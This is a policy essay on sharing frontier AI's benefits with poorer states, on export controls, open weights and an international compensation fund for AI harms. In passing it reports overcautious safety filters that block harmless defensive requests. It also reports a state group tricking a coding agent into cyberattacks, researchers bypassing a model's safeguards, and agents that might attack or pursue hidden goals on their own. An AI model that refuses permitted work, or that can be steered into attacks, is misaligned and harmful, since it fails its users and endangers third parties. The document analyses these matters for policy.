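| Proposal | Larger share of gains | Lower risk | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN fund | yes, for the poorest states | slightly, if it pays for staff who can handle incidents | over the fund, not over AI companies |
| Windfall clause | possibly very large, but much later | no | only if recipients help to run the trust |
| Token tax | modest, and largest where people use AI most | no | over the revenue only |
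| South Centre's demands | yes, if someone pays | possibly, through better safety standards | yes, over standards |
| China's organisation | depends on what it provides | only if it restrains Chinese developers | within the organisation |

A grant can make a country richer without making it safer or more influential. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) describes a more ambitious arrangement, in which an international body established by treaty would develop advanced AI with the aim of reducing its risks, share the benefits fairly among participating states, and give influence to states that would otherwise have none. The arrangement would need the United States and China to join, and they have the most to lose by sharing control.

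### Dependence on the giver

A gift can also give the donor power over the recipient. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways. A frontier state could restrict a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to lift the restriction in return for a concession. Or it could wait until the recipient's schools and hospitals relied on its models, then threaten to cut off access. The American licensing order of June 2026 showed that even allies can lose access overnight.

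A donor can cancel cloud credits at any time, but it can't easily recover money already spent, chips in the recipient's own building or a model the recipient's engineers have downloaded. A country that fears dependence should therefore prefer money, chips or downloadable models to cloud credits, although downloaded models can also spread dangerous capabilities. If it does use cloud services, it could reduce the risk of losing access by using two suppliers and insisting on a long notice period.

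### Capture by elites

Shared access to AI mostly helps people who are already online. Dennis and colleagues cite a study in Sub-Saharan Africa in which 47% of urban residents but only 12% of rural residents had internet access. Free AI subscriptions there could widen the gap between urban and rural areas.

If states share the benefits as money, officials may keep it or spend it on their supporters. *Position* notes that governments living on oil income have less reason to look after their citizens. A government living on AI transfers could have the same weak incentive, although the paper exaggerates in claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman, both high-income countries, live in abject poverty. Paying individuals directly would bypass the treasury, but foreigners would then decide who gets money inside another country. Publishing every payment would be less intrusive and would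 let local journalists and auditors track where the money goes.

### Weaker incentives

Critics of redistribution argue that companies will invest less if they have to share their gains. *Position* cites evidence that high taxes reduce patents and influence where innovative companies locate. This objection is serious for a very high tax but weak for a 1% levy. The AI developers that Epoch AI studied spent two to three times their revenue, so the levy would add at most 0.5% to their costs. Under a windfall clause, a company would owe nothing until its profits were enormous.

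Benefit-sharing could discourage developers in the recipient country more than those in the donor country. If an American company gives schools in Nairobi a free AI tutor, a local company may be unable to sell them a better one in Swahili. Giving the schools money to choose their own tutor would help the pupils without driving out the local company.

### Payment in place of safety

Payment could also make developer states less careful. In an experiment at day-care centres in Haifa, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of being late. A government that pays into a fund could similarly treat its payment as buying the right to take the risk.

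Recipients might also object less, even though State B would still be better off with a lower risk, however much it received. State B would receive money every year, while the catastrophe might never happen, and it might not want to annoy the state that pays. If the payments were dividends from AI companies, State B would also lose money whenever a safety rule reduced the companies' profits.

Governments could make the payments depend on safety. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses benefit-sharing as a way to attract countries to a safety treaty, whose certified members would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. This would help prevent misuse, but State B's complaint is mainly about State A's companies, so the conditions need to apply to those companies too. A levy could charge developers 1% of revenue if they pass independent tests and 3% if they don't.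 The difference for a company with $65 billion in revenue would be $1.3 billion a year, enough to pay for a great deal of testing.

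## Demanding access to frontier AI while objecting to its risks

Many governments that ask for a share of AI's benefits also object to its dangers. A critic can call this inconsistent, because giving more people access to AI sooner adds to those dangers. Customers' payments help fund the next frontier model, and some customers might misuse the current one. Whether the criticism is fair depends on what the government is asking for.

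### Four kinds of access

| Kind of access | Example | Who can end it | Main added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a finished model | a hospital subscribes to a chatbot | the developer or its government | more money for the next model, and misuse by some customers |
| Use for defence | a security agency searches its own systems for flaws | the developer or its government | attackers get the same tool through a leak or a stolen account |
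| Possession of weights (the trained parameters) | a ministry runs a downloaded model on its own computers | nobody outside the ministry | anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards |
| Ability to train | a state builds its own frontier model | that state, or its chip suppliers | one more developer that could cause a catastrophe |

Ordinary use probably adds least to the risk. If a country's residents spend $50 million a year on American AI, they provide about 0.04% of the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Letting more countries use an existing model doesn't require anyone to train a new one, though pressure to release it earlier could shorten testing. A developer can also watch for misuse and close accounts, but this doesn't always work. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about thirty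 organisations. By Anthropic's account, which nobody has independently verified, the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

Cyber defenders need a model with fewer safeguards, because it must find flaws and show whether an attacker could exploit them. Giving access to a few closely monitored security teams adds little risk, and when those teams fix flaws in widely used software, they also protect people elsewhere. The risk grows with the number of teams given access, especially if some of them also spy on journalists or neighbouring states.

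The risk from access to a model's weights depends on the model. A ministry adds almost nothing to the danger of catastrophe by asking for computers to run a model anyone can already download, but it could add a great deal by asking a company to publish a model more dangerous than any now public.

The risk from training models also varies. A university that trains a small Swahili model doesn't threaten humanity, but a new frontier developer could. In the earlier example of five developers, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, adding a sixth with the same chance raises the total risk from 9.6% to 11.4%.

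### The American export restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees and others living in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) criticizes the government's letter for giving no specific details of the security concern.

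According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after hearing that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The worry was reasonable, since a complete bypass would have given the public something like Mythos 5. But the researchers had only got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but 24tv.ua reports that some cybersecurity experts also questioned the order. If they were right, the order did little to stop attackers, who could have used an older model.

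| Date in 2026 | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | the public | a small group of trusted partners |
| 12 June | none | none |
| 26 June | none | approved American organisations |
| 1 July | the public worldwide | approved American organisations, with foreign partners' access still under discussion the day before |

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Ordinary users, both American and foreign, had lost Fable 5 for 19 days, but foreign security teams that relied on Mythos 5 had to wait longer than American ones.

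National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI that month to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* calls the result a de facto licensing regime, in which officials decide who may use American models.

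G7 leaders met in France five days after the order. French President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but criticised the ban as "strictly nationalist" and pleaded for access, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI and Democracies to Cooperate* (2026). Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi said democracies should have free access to advanced AI to protect their critical infrastructure, 24tv.ua reported. The charge of inconsistency is weak against these requests because both leaders were asking for use and defence, which add the least risk.

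The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to get around the American block, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). It would guarantee access for friendly governments and companies, which would be expected to use the models to strengthen their own security and counter rivals such as China. A small state that trades with both powers might not qualify. An American framework of January 2025 had sorted countries into tiers, with eighteen close allies at the top and limits on computing power for most others. The next administration withdrew it that May, before its main obligations took effect. Gupta and Reddie object that such tiers ration access by wealth and alliances rather than by demonstrated risk of misuse.

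Refusing the safer kinds of access can also increase demand for the riskier ones. Macron promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation broke down. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that the ban led European and Asian customers to look for other suppliers, and that open models appeal to them because no country can suddenly ban their use. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese AI. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation, where the United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Unlike duplicate satellites, duplicate frontier AI developers would add to the risk of catastrophe.

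### Defenders without the best tools

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a state can be denied frontier AI for its defence while its attackers keep tools nearly as good. A hospital has to obey a licensing order, but a criminal can use a stolen account, or download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

In July 2026, British and American government testers measured how good those tools were by examining Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models finished it in six or seven. Another test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed the most serious type of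 break-in, and the best closed models averaged 20. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have found them less useful for an attack.

These results weaken the argument a little. An attacker using Kimi K3 was dangerous but well behind the frontier, and a ministry cut off from American models could use Kimi K3 too. The ministry would be at a disadvantage mainly against attackers who had found a way to misuse a closed model or had more skilled staff. However, Kimi K3's developer recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, which many ministries don't have.

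AI that a country can't use also gives it some protection. If an American company uses Mythos 5 to find a flaw in Windows and Microsoft fixes it, Vanuatu can install the update. China Books Review's *Before parity* predicts that even China will benefit this way. But somebody has to install the update, and foreign companies are unlikely to look for flaws in a government benefits website that a local contractor built ten years ago. Denying a country defensive tools therefore matters most for systems that only its government uses.

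Most AI-assisted attacks so far have exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and outdated software. Woodward and Rogoyski think that spending on fixing these weaknesses would almost certainly protect a poor state more today than spending on training a model. A government with one security technician would probably benefit more from hiring a second than from getting access to Mythos 5. Frontier access will become more valuable if models become able to break into well-maintained systems cheaply.

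Hugging Face provides an example from inside the United States. It said it had defended itself with a Chinese model because that model was less restricted. Safeguards can therefore hinder defenders even without an export ban, because a request to analyse an attack can look like a request to carry one out. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty. It deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests, and the filter it added in June blocks still more during routine coding. Hugging Face's experience is a good argument for approving hospitals and security teams in advance, including foreign ones, so that they don't have to look for a less restricted model during an attack. It doesn't show that everyone should have an unrestricted model, and Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models because it hosts them.

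### The nuclear bargain

CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could become a model for AI. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It exchanges three promises:

- States without nuclear weapons agree never to acquire them, and let international inspectors check their nuclear material.
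- All members keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology, and those able to help others obtain it should do so.
- All members agree to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. This matters most for the five members allowed to have the weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China.

The first promise has held better than many people expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. Besides the original five, they are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

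Many states without nuclear weapons think the five nuclear powers that promised to disarm have broken the bargain. After more than half a century, none of the five has disarmed, and all are modernising their weapons. The nuclear powers cite cuts as progress, and the world's stockpile has fallen from around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But New START, the last treaty limiting the largest American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The promise to disarm also has no deadline, although inspectors can check every year whether the other states are keeping their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

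States without nuclear weapons gave up some leverage in 1995, when members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended its original 25-year term indefinitely. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The promise of peaceful access has caused resentment too. Countries that export nuclear technology restrict sales of uranium enrichment equipment, because the same equipment can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. They had reason to be careful, since India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. But in 2008 the exporters lifted their main restrictions on civilian nuclear trade with India, which had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This gave countries that had given up the bomb fair reason to question what they had gained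 in return.

### Whether an AI version could hold

In an AI version of the bargain, most states would agree not to train frontier models or help others misuse them. In return, they would get access to finished models, including for defence, and the states hosting frontier developers would accept limits on development.

Most developing countries would have little to offer in a bargain that gave states access to frontier AI in return for not training it themselves. Sweden had done serious research on a nuclear weapon before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its promise not to build one had some value. Belize can't train a frontier model, so other states would give it little for promising not to. France or India could ask for more. Such a bargain would reward the states most able to train frontier models, and Belize would need to offer something else, such as controlling misuse on its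 territory.

Peaceful use would also be harder to separate from dangerous use with AI than with nuclear technology. The uranium in most power station fuel is less than 5% uranium-235, while a bomb needs around 90%, so a country can have the fuel without having a bomb. An AI model that can find software flaws for people who want to fix them can also find them for people who want to exploit them. Hosted access, which lets the developer monitor what customers do, is the nearest equivalent to a supplier delivering reactor fuel and taking it back after use. Inspectors could probably find a large new data centre more easily than a copy of a model's weights on a disk.

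The limits on frontier development would have to start at the same time as the other states' duties. A country that gave up the bomb became somewhat safer if its neighbours did the same, even while the five recognised nuclear states kept their weapons. With AI, much of the danger comes from the leading developers themselves, so Belize would gain little safety from a treaty that didn't limit them. Members could also avoid the mistake of 1995, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended indefinitely, by making the agreement expire every five years unless they renewed it. But a threat to leave would still have little effect if it came from a state that couldn't build a frontier model. The Netherlands, which hosts ASML, could enforce the agreement more effectively by withholding chipmaking machines.

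An exchange between the two leading powers might be easier. *Before parity* suggests that the United States could offer China highly controlled access to Mythos in return for restraint. China would have some reason to keep its promise while it wanted the access, but it would lose that reason once a Chinese model was as good. Such a deal could buy time, but it probably couldn't last as long as the nuclear treaty.

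### Wanting access and a slower pace

A government can want frontier AI development to slow down and still want a fair share of the benefits if it goes ahead, just as a villager who votes against a dam and loses can still ask for electricity from it.

The two-state example shows why State B would want both access to AI and slower development. Suppose that, if things go well, State B gains 0.2 units without access and 1.2 with it, and that slower development cuts the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 2%. The table gives State B's expected net gain.

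| | Faster development, 5% risk | Slower development, 2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Without access | −0.31 | about 0 |
| With access | 0.64 | 0.98 |

State B benefits from slower development with or without access, and from access at either speed, so it can consistently ask for both. But if State A made it choose, State B would take access with a 5% risk over restraint without access. It would choose restraint only if faster development carried a risk of more than about 11%. A rich state could therefore get some governments to drop their safety objections by offering them access, while giving up little itself.

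The example also supports a stronger version of the critic's charge, because State B's access could endanger other countries. Suppose development continues at a 5% risk and State B's access adds to that. State B still gains unless its access adds more than about 8.5 percentage points, but the world as a whole loses if it adds more than about 0.09 points, because everyone else bears nearly all the extra danger. If the added risk fell between those limits, State B could demand access without contradicting itself, but it would be imposing a risk on others for its own benefit, which is what it accuses State A of doing.

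One small country's ordinary use of a hosted model almost certainly adds less than 0.09 points to the risk. A new frontier developer could easily add more, so France's plan to build frontier AI is harder to defend than a request from Belize for access.

### Open release of highly capable weights

The conflict is hardest to avoid when a government asks companies to publish the weights of their most capable models. A country that has downloaded the weights can keep using the model even if a foreign government wants to cut it off, but criminals can download them too, and nobody can shut down their copies.

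Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* why releasing a model's weights needs more caution than a hosted release. The company can't recall the model or see who is using it and for what. Users can remove the safeguards and share the altered version, and they don't have to install the company's fixes.

Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on ordinary, harmless data made models less safe. A health ministry that adapted a model to Hausa could therefore damage the model's safeguards without knowing it. The ministry would need to retest the adapted model, which requires specialists that many poor states lack.

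The framework recommends stricter limits for open models than for hosted ones, because fewer controls remain after release. It does so even though one of the two organisations behind it, Z.AI, develops open-weight models and so had a commercial reason to play down their dangers. However, the framework leaves out loss of control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse. That seems too relaxed, because if testers discovered after release that a model was secretly pursuing its own goals, the developer could not shut down every copy.

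There are also good arguments for openness. Outsiders can check a developer's claims, and researchers can adapt models to languages that companies neglect. Tse and colleagues also expect misuse of the largest open models to come mostly from well-resourced groups, because the models need so much hardware. The poorest governments cannot afford that hardware either, so publishing the weights of the most capable models may help them less than supporters of openness suggest.

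Delaying the release of a model's weights would reduce some of the risk. If defenders had the model for six months first, they could find and fix many of the software flaws it would otherwise help criminals exploit. A delay would do less against biological weapons, because people can't install an update against a new virus. Weights that would help someone make such a weapon should probably stay private until much better protection exists, even if a developing country would benefit from them in other ways.

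That country could instead ask for hosted access, with an older open model as a backup. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the computers needed to run such a backup for essential government services would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Several small states could share the computers.

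## The climate loss and damage fund as a template for AI harms

A small state with hosted AI and a backup model could still lose its customs system or hospital records to an AI-enabled attack. Climate negotiators have argued for 35 years about who should pay when a country suffers harm it did little to cause. Their main answer is the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage, which had paid no money by November 2026.

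### From an insurance pool to a voluntary fund

In December 1991, Vanuatu submitted a proposal from AOSIS, the small islands' alliance, for an International Insurance Pool. Industrialised countries would pay into the pool, which would compensate low-lying developing countries for damage from rising seas. The main drafter, a maritime and insurance lawyer named Michael Wilford, took the formula for contributions from a 1963 convention under which European governments share the cost of nuclear accidents. Half of each government's nuclear contribution depended on the size of its economy and half on the power of its reactors. Wilford replaced reactor power with the previous year's carbon dioxide emissions.

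The pool would have paid nothing for at least ten years, and then only if both the sea level and its rate of rise had passed agreed thresholds. Assessors would have valued buildings and land in advance to avoid disputes after a flood over what they had been worth. For losses without a market price, such as a homeland, the proposal left the sum to negotiation.

Wilford avoided asking any country to accept legal blame, because nobody could trace a particular flood to a particular country's emissions. Industrialised countries opposed the pool anyway, and negotiators left it out of the 1992 climate convention.

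The 2015 Paris Agreement includes an article on loss and damage, but governments specified when they adopted the agreement that the article gives no basis for liability or compensation. In 2021, rich countries rejected a request from 134 developing countries for a loss and damage finance facility. A year later in Egypt, governments agreed to create a fund, again on the understanding that it did not involve liability. They approved its rules in Dubai in 2023, and the fund called for its first applications in November 2025.

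Excluding liability probably made the agreement possible. It also means no country owes the fund anything, so its size depends on what governments choose to give.

### The fund's rules and money

The fund's board has 26 members, 14 from developing countries and 12 from developed ones. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs four-fifths of the votes, so either group can block it. The World Bank hosts the secretariat.

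Any developing country can apply for a grant and receive it directly into its budget, according to LGMA's *COP30 outcomes on Climate Finance and Loss & Damage*, a summary by the group representing local governments in the climate talks. News Ghana's *Loss and Damage Fund Approves US$250 Million for Climate-Hit Nations* reports that grants in the start-up phase range from $5 million to $20 million. At least half of the money must go to small island states and the least developed countries.

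By March 2026, 27 countries had pledged $822 million, led by the United Arab Emirates with $100 million and Germany with $98 million, according to Hindustan Times' *In a first, UN's Loss and Damage Fund sets aside $21.6 million*. The United States pledged $17.5 million in 2023 and left the fund's board in March 2025. Sources disagree on how much the fund has received. Hindustan Times gives total grant contributions of $630 million, while a campaigner said in Dawn's *Frontline communities face longer wait for funds* (2026) that the fund had received less than $500 million. The higher figure may include signed agreements that donors have not yet paid.

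| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Paid out by November 2026 | nothing |
| Available for the first grants | $342 million |
| Total pledges | $822 million |
| First requests from developing countries | $2.8 billion |
| Estimated climate losses in developing countries, per year by 2030 | $290–580 billion |

The bottom row comes from a 2018 study by the economists Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino. Their range is wide and depends on uncertain assumptions about warming and adaptation. Even at the low end, the combined pledges would cover about one day of losses.

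The climate loss and damage fund received 176 requests from 119 countries, according to its account of the July 2026 board meeting (FRLD, 2026). The board responded by raising the money available from $250 million to $342 million, which is only 12% of what countries asked for. It had expected to consider grants for Haiti, Jamaica, Nigeria and Ivory Coast at that meeting but postponed all decisions until December. One reason to wait was that those four projects would have used about 30% of the original budget before the board had reviewed most of the others.

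Floods in Nepal in August 2026 killed at least 1,000 people and tested whether the fund could act faster. Nepal asked for a special decision, and in October the board set aside $20 million plus $1.6 million in fees, but Nepal still had to submit a formal application. The total was less than 1% of the floods' estimated cost of $2.56 billion. "We are not an emergency response fund," one of the board's co-chairs said in AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026).

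The November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, COP31, did little to change this. The European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed overall pact, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). An early draft on the fund asked the board to prioritise rapid payments and consider automatic triggers for them, according to Hong (2026) in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*, written for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. The negotiators' co-chairs removed this request because governments disagreed. The final text also omitted earlier wording on adequate and predictable resources. Donors will have another chance to contribute when the fund's first formal replenishment begins in 2027, according to the UN climate body (UNFCCC, 2025).

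### Which AI harms would count

An AI fund could copy the climate fund's grants to governments, but it would need a narrower purpose than paying for any harm from AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) classifies cross-border risks by their complexity and by how long the response takes. Insurance works best when the victims are easy to identify, the harm is easy to measure and the response is short. A cyberattack that closes a port fits this description fairly well, unlike the slow effect of biased systems on a culture.

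The fund could therefore cover sudden attacks and failures that cost a state at least 1% of its annual output or stop an essential service for a week. This would leave out the gradual loss of office jobs, which could do more damage to the Philippines than any cyberattack. Nobody could reliably separate jobs lost to AI from those lost to a recession or a cheaper competitor, so tax revenue or aid would be a better way to help those workers than a compensation claim.

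Deaths would need a separate rule from financial losses, since patients may die when a hospital loses its records. The international scheme for Covid vaccine injuries tied its payments to average income in the victim's country, so a death in a poorer country brought less compensation. Paying the same sum for every death would be fairer and simpler to administer.

### What would trigger a payment

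Some disaster insurance pays automatically when a measurement such as rainfall passes an agreed level, so the money can arrive quickly, before anyone has assessed the damage. But the measurement can be wrong. After a severe drought in Malawi in 2016, an African Union insurance scheme at first calculated that it owed nothing, because its model assumed that farmers grew slower-maturing maize than they did. It eventually paid $8.1 million, about 2% of the estimated loss.

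An AI fund could reduce this problem by paying in two stages. It would make a small payment within days if, for example, independent technicians confirmed that a national payment system had been down for 72 hours. This first payment wouldn't depend on the cause, since the country needs the same emergency help whether or not the attacker used AI. A larger payment would follow once investigators had established the damage and AI's role in it.

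### How a country would show the cause

The cause of harm should often be easier to establish for AI than for a storm. No single party is responsible for a storm, and scientists can only estimate how much climate change raised its likelihood or severity. But an AI agent leaves records of what it did, as in the Australian Medicare breach.

However, the company that might have to pay usually holds the best evidence, and OpenAI took weeks to record that breach. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on private machines, the developer may have no record of the attack. The fund could require participating companies to keep logs for two years and give them to investigators. If a company refused, investigators could presume that its model was responsible unless the company proved otherwise. Tran notes that recent legal reforms and proposals use similar presumptions to help victims of opaque AI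 systems.

Investigators would also have to decide whether AI made a difference. If an agent attacked a port on its own initiative, there would have been no attack without it, and AI's share of the harm is 100%. A criminal who used AI might have attacked anyway. Climate scientists have a formula for a similar problem with extreme weather, and the AI version would be:

**AI's share = 1 − (chance of such an attack without AI ÷ chance with AI)**

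If AI had raised the annual chance of a successful attack from 2% to 5%, its share would be 1 − 2/5, or 60%. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to find because attack rates also change with the number of criminals and the quality of defences. As more attackers routinely use AI, the attack rate without it will also become harder to observe. The fund might eventually do better to cover every severe cyberattack on a poor state, regardless of AI's share.

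### Who would pay and who would decide

The 1991 formula adapts well to AI if compute replaces emissions. Each state's contribution would then depend equally on its compute and the size of its economy. Governments could use the same formula to share the cost of testing, and the United States would pay almost half. Poor states should be exempt, as they were in the islands' proposal. Governments could raise the money through a levy on AI companies' revenue, so that taxpayers do not subsidise the companies.

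A mandatory formula would be a large improvement on pledges. Governments also shouldn't copy the climate fund's exclusion of liability. It is easier to defend for climate change, to which billions of people contribute, than for an attack by one company's AI agent. An AI fund could pay the victim quickly and then recover the money from the company responsible. The United States would probably object, as it has to climate compensation, and the fund would be much weaker without it because it hosts most of the frontier developers.

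The board should set the rules and the budget but leave individual claims to a panel of technical investigators. Otherwise, governments that host developers could use a four-fifths voting rule to block claims against their own companies. The panel would also need to avoid ruling on which government, if any, had ordered an attack. Ruling only on whether a model was used, and not on who was behind the attack, should make its findings less political.

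### A $100 million attack

Suppose someone uses AI to disable the customs and payment systems of a state with a $2 billion economy. Ships can't unload, shops run short of food and civil servants go unpaid for weeks. The country loses 5% of its annual output, or $100 million. allAfrica's *Ethiopia* reports that African countries lose an average of 2% to 5% of output each year to climate extremes, so the loss from this attack would match the top of that range.

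| Basis for payment | Payment on a $100 million loss |
|---|---|
| The share of its costs that Nepal was promised | $0.8 million |
| The climate fund's smallest grant | $5 million |
| The average request to the climate fund | $15.9 million |
| The climate fund's largest grant | $20 million |
| AI fund, if a criminal used AI and AI's share was 60% | $60 million |
| AI fund, if an agent acted on its own | $100 million |

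The largest climate grant would leave the state $80 million short. A government can submit more than one project (Pakistan submitted three), but it seems very unlikely to get five maximum grants for one disaster when the fund can meet only 12% of requests. Timing would also be a problem, because the fund's first application period closed on 15 June 2026, and a state attacked the next day would have needed an extraordinary board meeting like Nepal's. The grants also pay for projects over several years, while this state would need cash for salaries within days.

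Under the AI rules, the state might receive $10 million in the first week and the remaining $50 million or $90 million after the investigation. If the total were $60 million, the United States would owe about $29 million under the formula, China $8 million and other contributors $23 million. Large economies could easily afford these sums for a single attack. The main obstacle would be getting governments to agree to a formula.

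### Nuclear, vaccine and oil-spill schemes

Other industries have compensation schemes that are older and better funded than the climate fund. Tran examines several of them and concludes that no single one would suit AI.

| Scheme | Who pays | What it handles best | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear liability | the reactor operator or its insurer, then governments | a large accident with a known operator | several companies may have built and altered a model |
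| Covid vaccine injury scheme | donors, through a small charge on each dose | many individual injuries in countries with weak courts | public money would cover private companies' risks |
| Oil-spill conventions | the shipowner, then companies that receive oil | spreading large costs across an industry | payments stop at a fixed limit |
| Climate fund | governments that volunteer | gradual harm with countless contributors | too little money |

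Nuclear operators generally have to pay for an accident even if they were not at fault. Under the Paris Convention on nuclear liability, a treaty mostly among European countries, the operator's insurance must cover at least €700 million, the national government adds at least €500 million, and the member governments together add at least €300 million. The operator's insurance alone would cover the $100 million attack. Victims claim only from the operator, so they don't have to work out which supplier made a faulty valve.

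The equivalent AI rule would make the developer pay for any harm its own agents caused. This is reasonable when one company trains a model and runs it on machines it controls. Tran doubts the rule would suit the wider industry, where a start-up in a poor country might adapt an American model and be unable to pay for a disaster. Compulsory insurance could also shut such firms out of the market. Both problems would shrink if the rule applied only to frontier developers and a common fund covered harm from altered open-weight models.

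Misuse by criminals is a harder case. A nuclear operator remains liable if terrorists attack its reactor, because it is responsible for guarding the site. An AI company could object that carmakers aren't liable when bank robbers use their cars. That objection is fair when a customer misuses an ordinary chatbot, but much weaker when someone steals a dangerous model that the company failed to protect. For ordinary misuse, a fund paid for by the whole industry would avoid holding a single developer liable for every crime committed with its model.

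The nuclear treaties also show how having two separate schemes can leave victims without coverage. Until the late 1980s, a country in the Paris Convention did not automatically owe compensation for damage in a country in the Vienna Convention. An AI scheme should pay victims in every developing country, including those whose governments haven't joined, because a country such as Belize can't choose which company's agent attacks it.

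The Covid vaccine scheme was designed for 92 low- and middle-income countries. Injured people had to show a link to the vaccine, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. The scheme could reach people in conflict zones, where a lawsuit would have been hopeless. A similar claims office would be useful if an AI failure harmed thousands of patients in different countries. But Tran points out that vaccines protect the public, while companies develop AI largely for profit. Using public money to cover their losses would let them keep the gains and make them less careful.

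Tran treats environmental harm mainly as a warning about slow, widespread damage, because each state can leave the cost to others. The oil-spill conventions are a more useful model for a sudden AI incident. The shipowner pays up to a limit, and then a fund pays, financed by companies that receive oil by sea in proportion to the quantity they receive. AI companies could contribute to a similar fund according to the compute they use, and it could pay even when nobody could identify the model behind an attack. But total compensation under the conventions is capped, and the cap can be far too low. After the tanker Prestige sank off Spain in 2002, about €170 million was available, while Spanish courts later put the damage at more than €1.4 billion.

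A combination of insurance and an industry fund would probably work best for AI. Frontier developers would insure themselves against harm by their own agents, and the fund would cover misuse, untraceable models and losses above the insured amount. Governments would need to pay only when both sources ran out.

### Disasters that exceed the money available

Insurance is cheapest when disasters happen independently. If 40 states each have a 2% chance per year of suffering the $100 million attack, their combined losses average $80 million a year. If the attacks are independent, a reserve of $300 million would cover the claims in about 99 years out of 100.

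But suppose all 40 states use the same software, and one flaw in it exposes them all at once. The average cost is still $80 million a year, but it now comes from a 2% chance each year of a $4 billion bill, nearly five times what countries have pledged to the climate fund. AI makes such a disaster more plausible, because many copies of one agent can attack the same flaw in different countries on the same day. The AI fund would need guarantees from large governments as well as its own savings.

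The company responsible may not be able to pay either. Before the Fukushima nuclear disaster in 2011, the plant's operator had 120 billion yen of accident cover. Compensation has since passed 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times as much, and the Japanese government had to take control of the company to keep it operating. AI developers that spend more than they earn could go bankrupt after a much smaller disaster, unless they had already bought insurance or deposited money with a third party. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so money can help only by making it less likely.

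### Whether prepaid liability would deter companies

Under prepaid liability, a company would pay for possible harm in advance through an insurance premium, a deposit or a charge based on the risk. In November 2025, Yoshua Bengio told the Financial Times that governments should force AI companies to buy insurance like that of nuclear operators. This would make compensation more reliable, but its effect on safety would depend on whether careful companies paid less.

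Suppose a developer's agents have a 3% chance per year of causing a $100 million attack, and spending $1 million on better isolation would cut the chance to 1%. The expected harm would fall from $3 million to $1 million. A company that pays for all the harm it causes would save $2 million on average, so it should buy the improvement. If an industry fund pays instead, and the company provides 40% of the fund's money regardless of its safety, it would save only $0.8 million, which is less than the improvement costs, so it may not buy it. Companies should therefore pay a substantial part of each loss themselves, or pay a premium that falls when they improve their safety.

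Insurers have a reason to inspect their customers and charge careless ones more, which Tran describes as a form of private regulation. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $2 billion or kills everyone.

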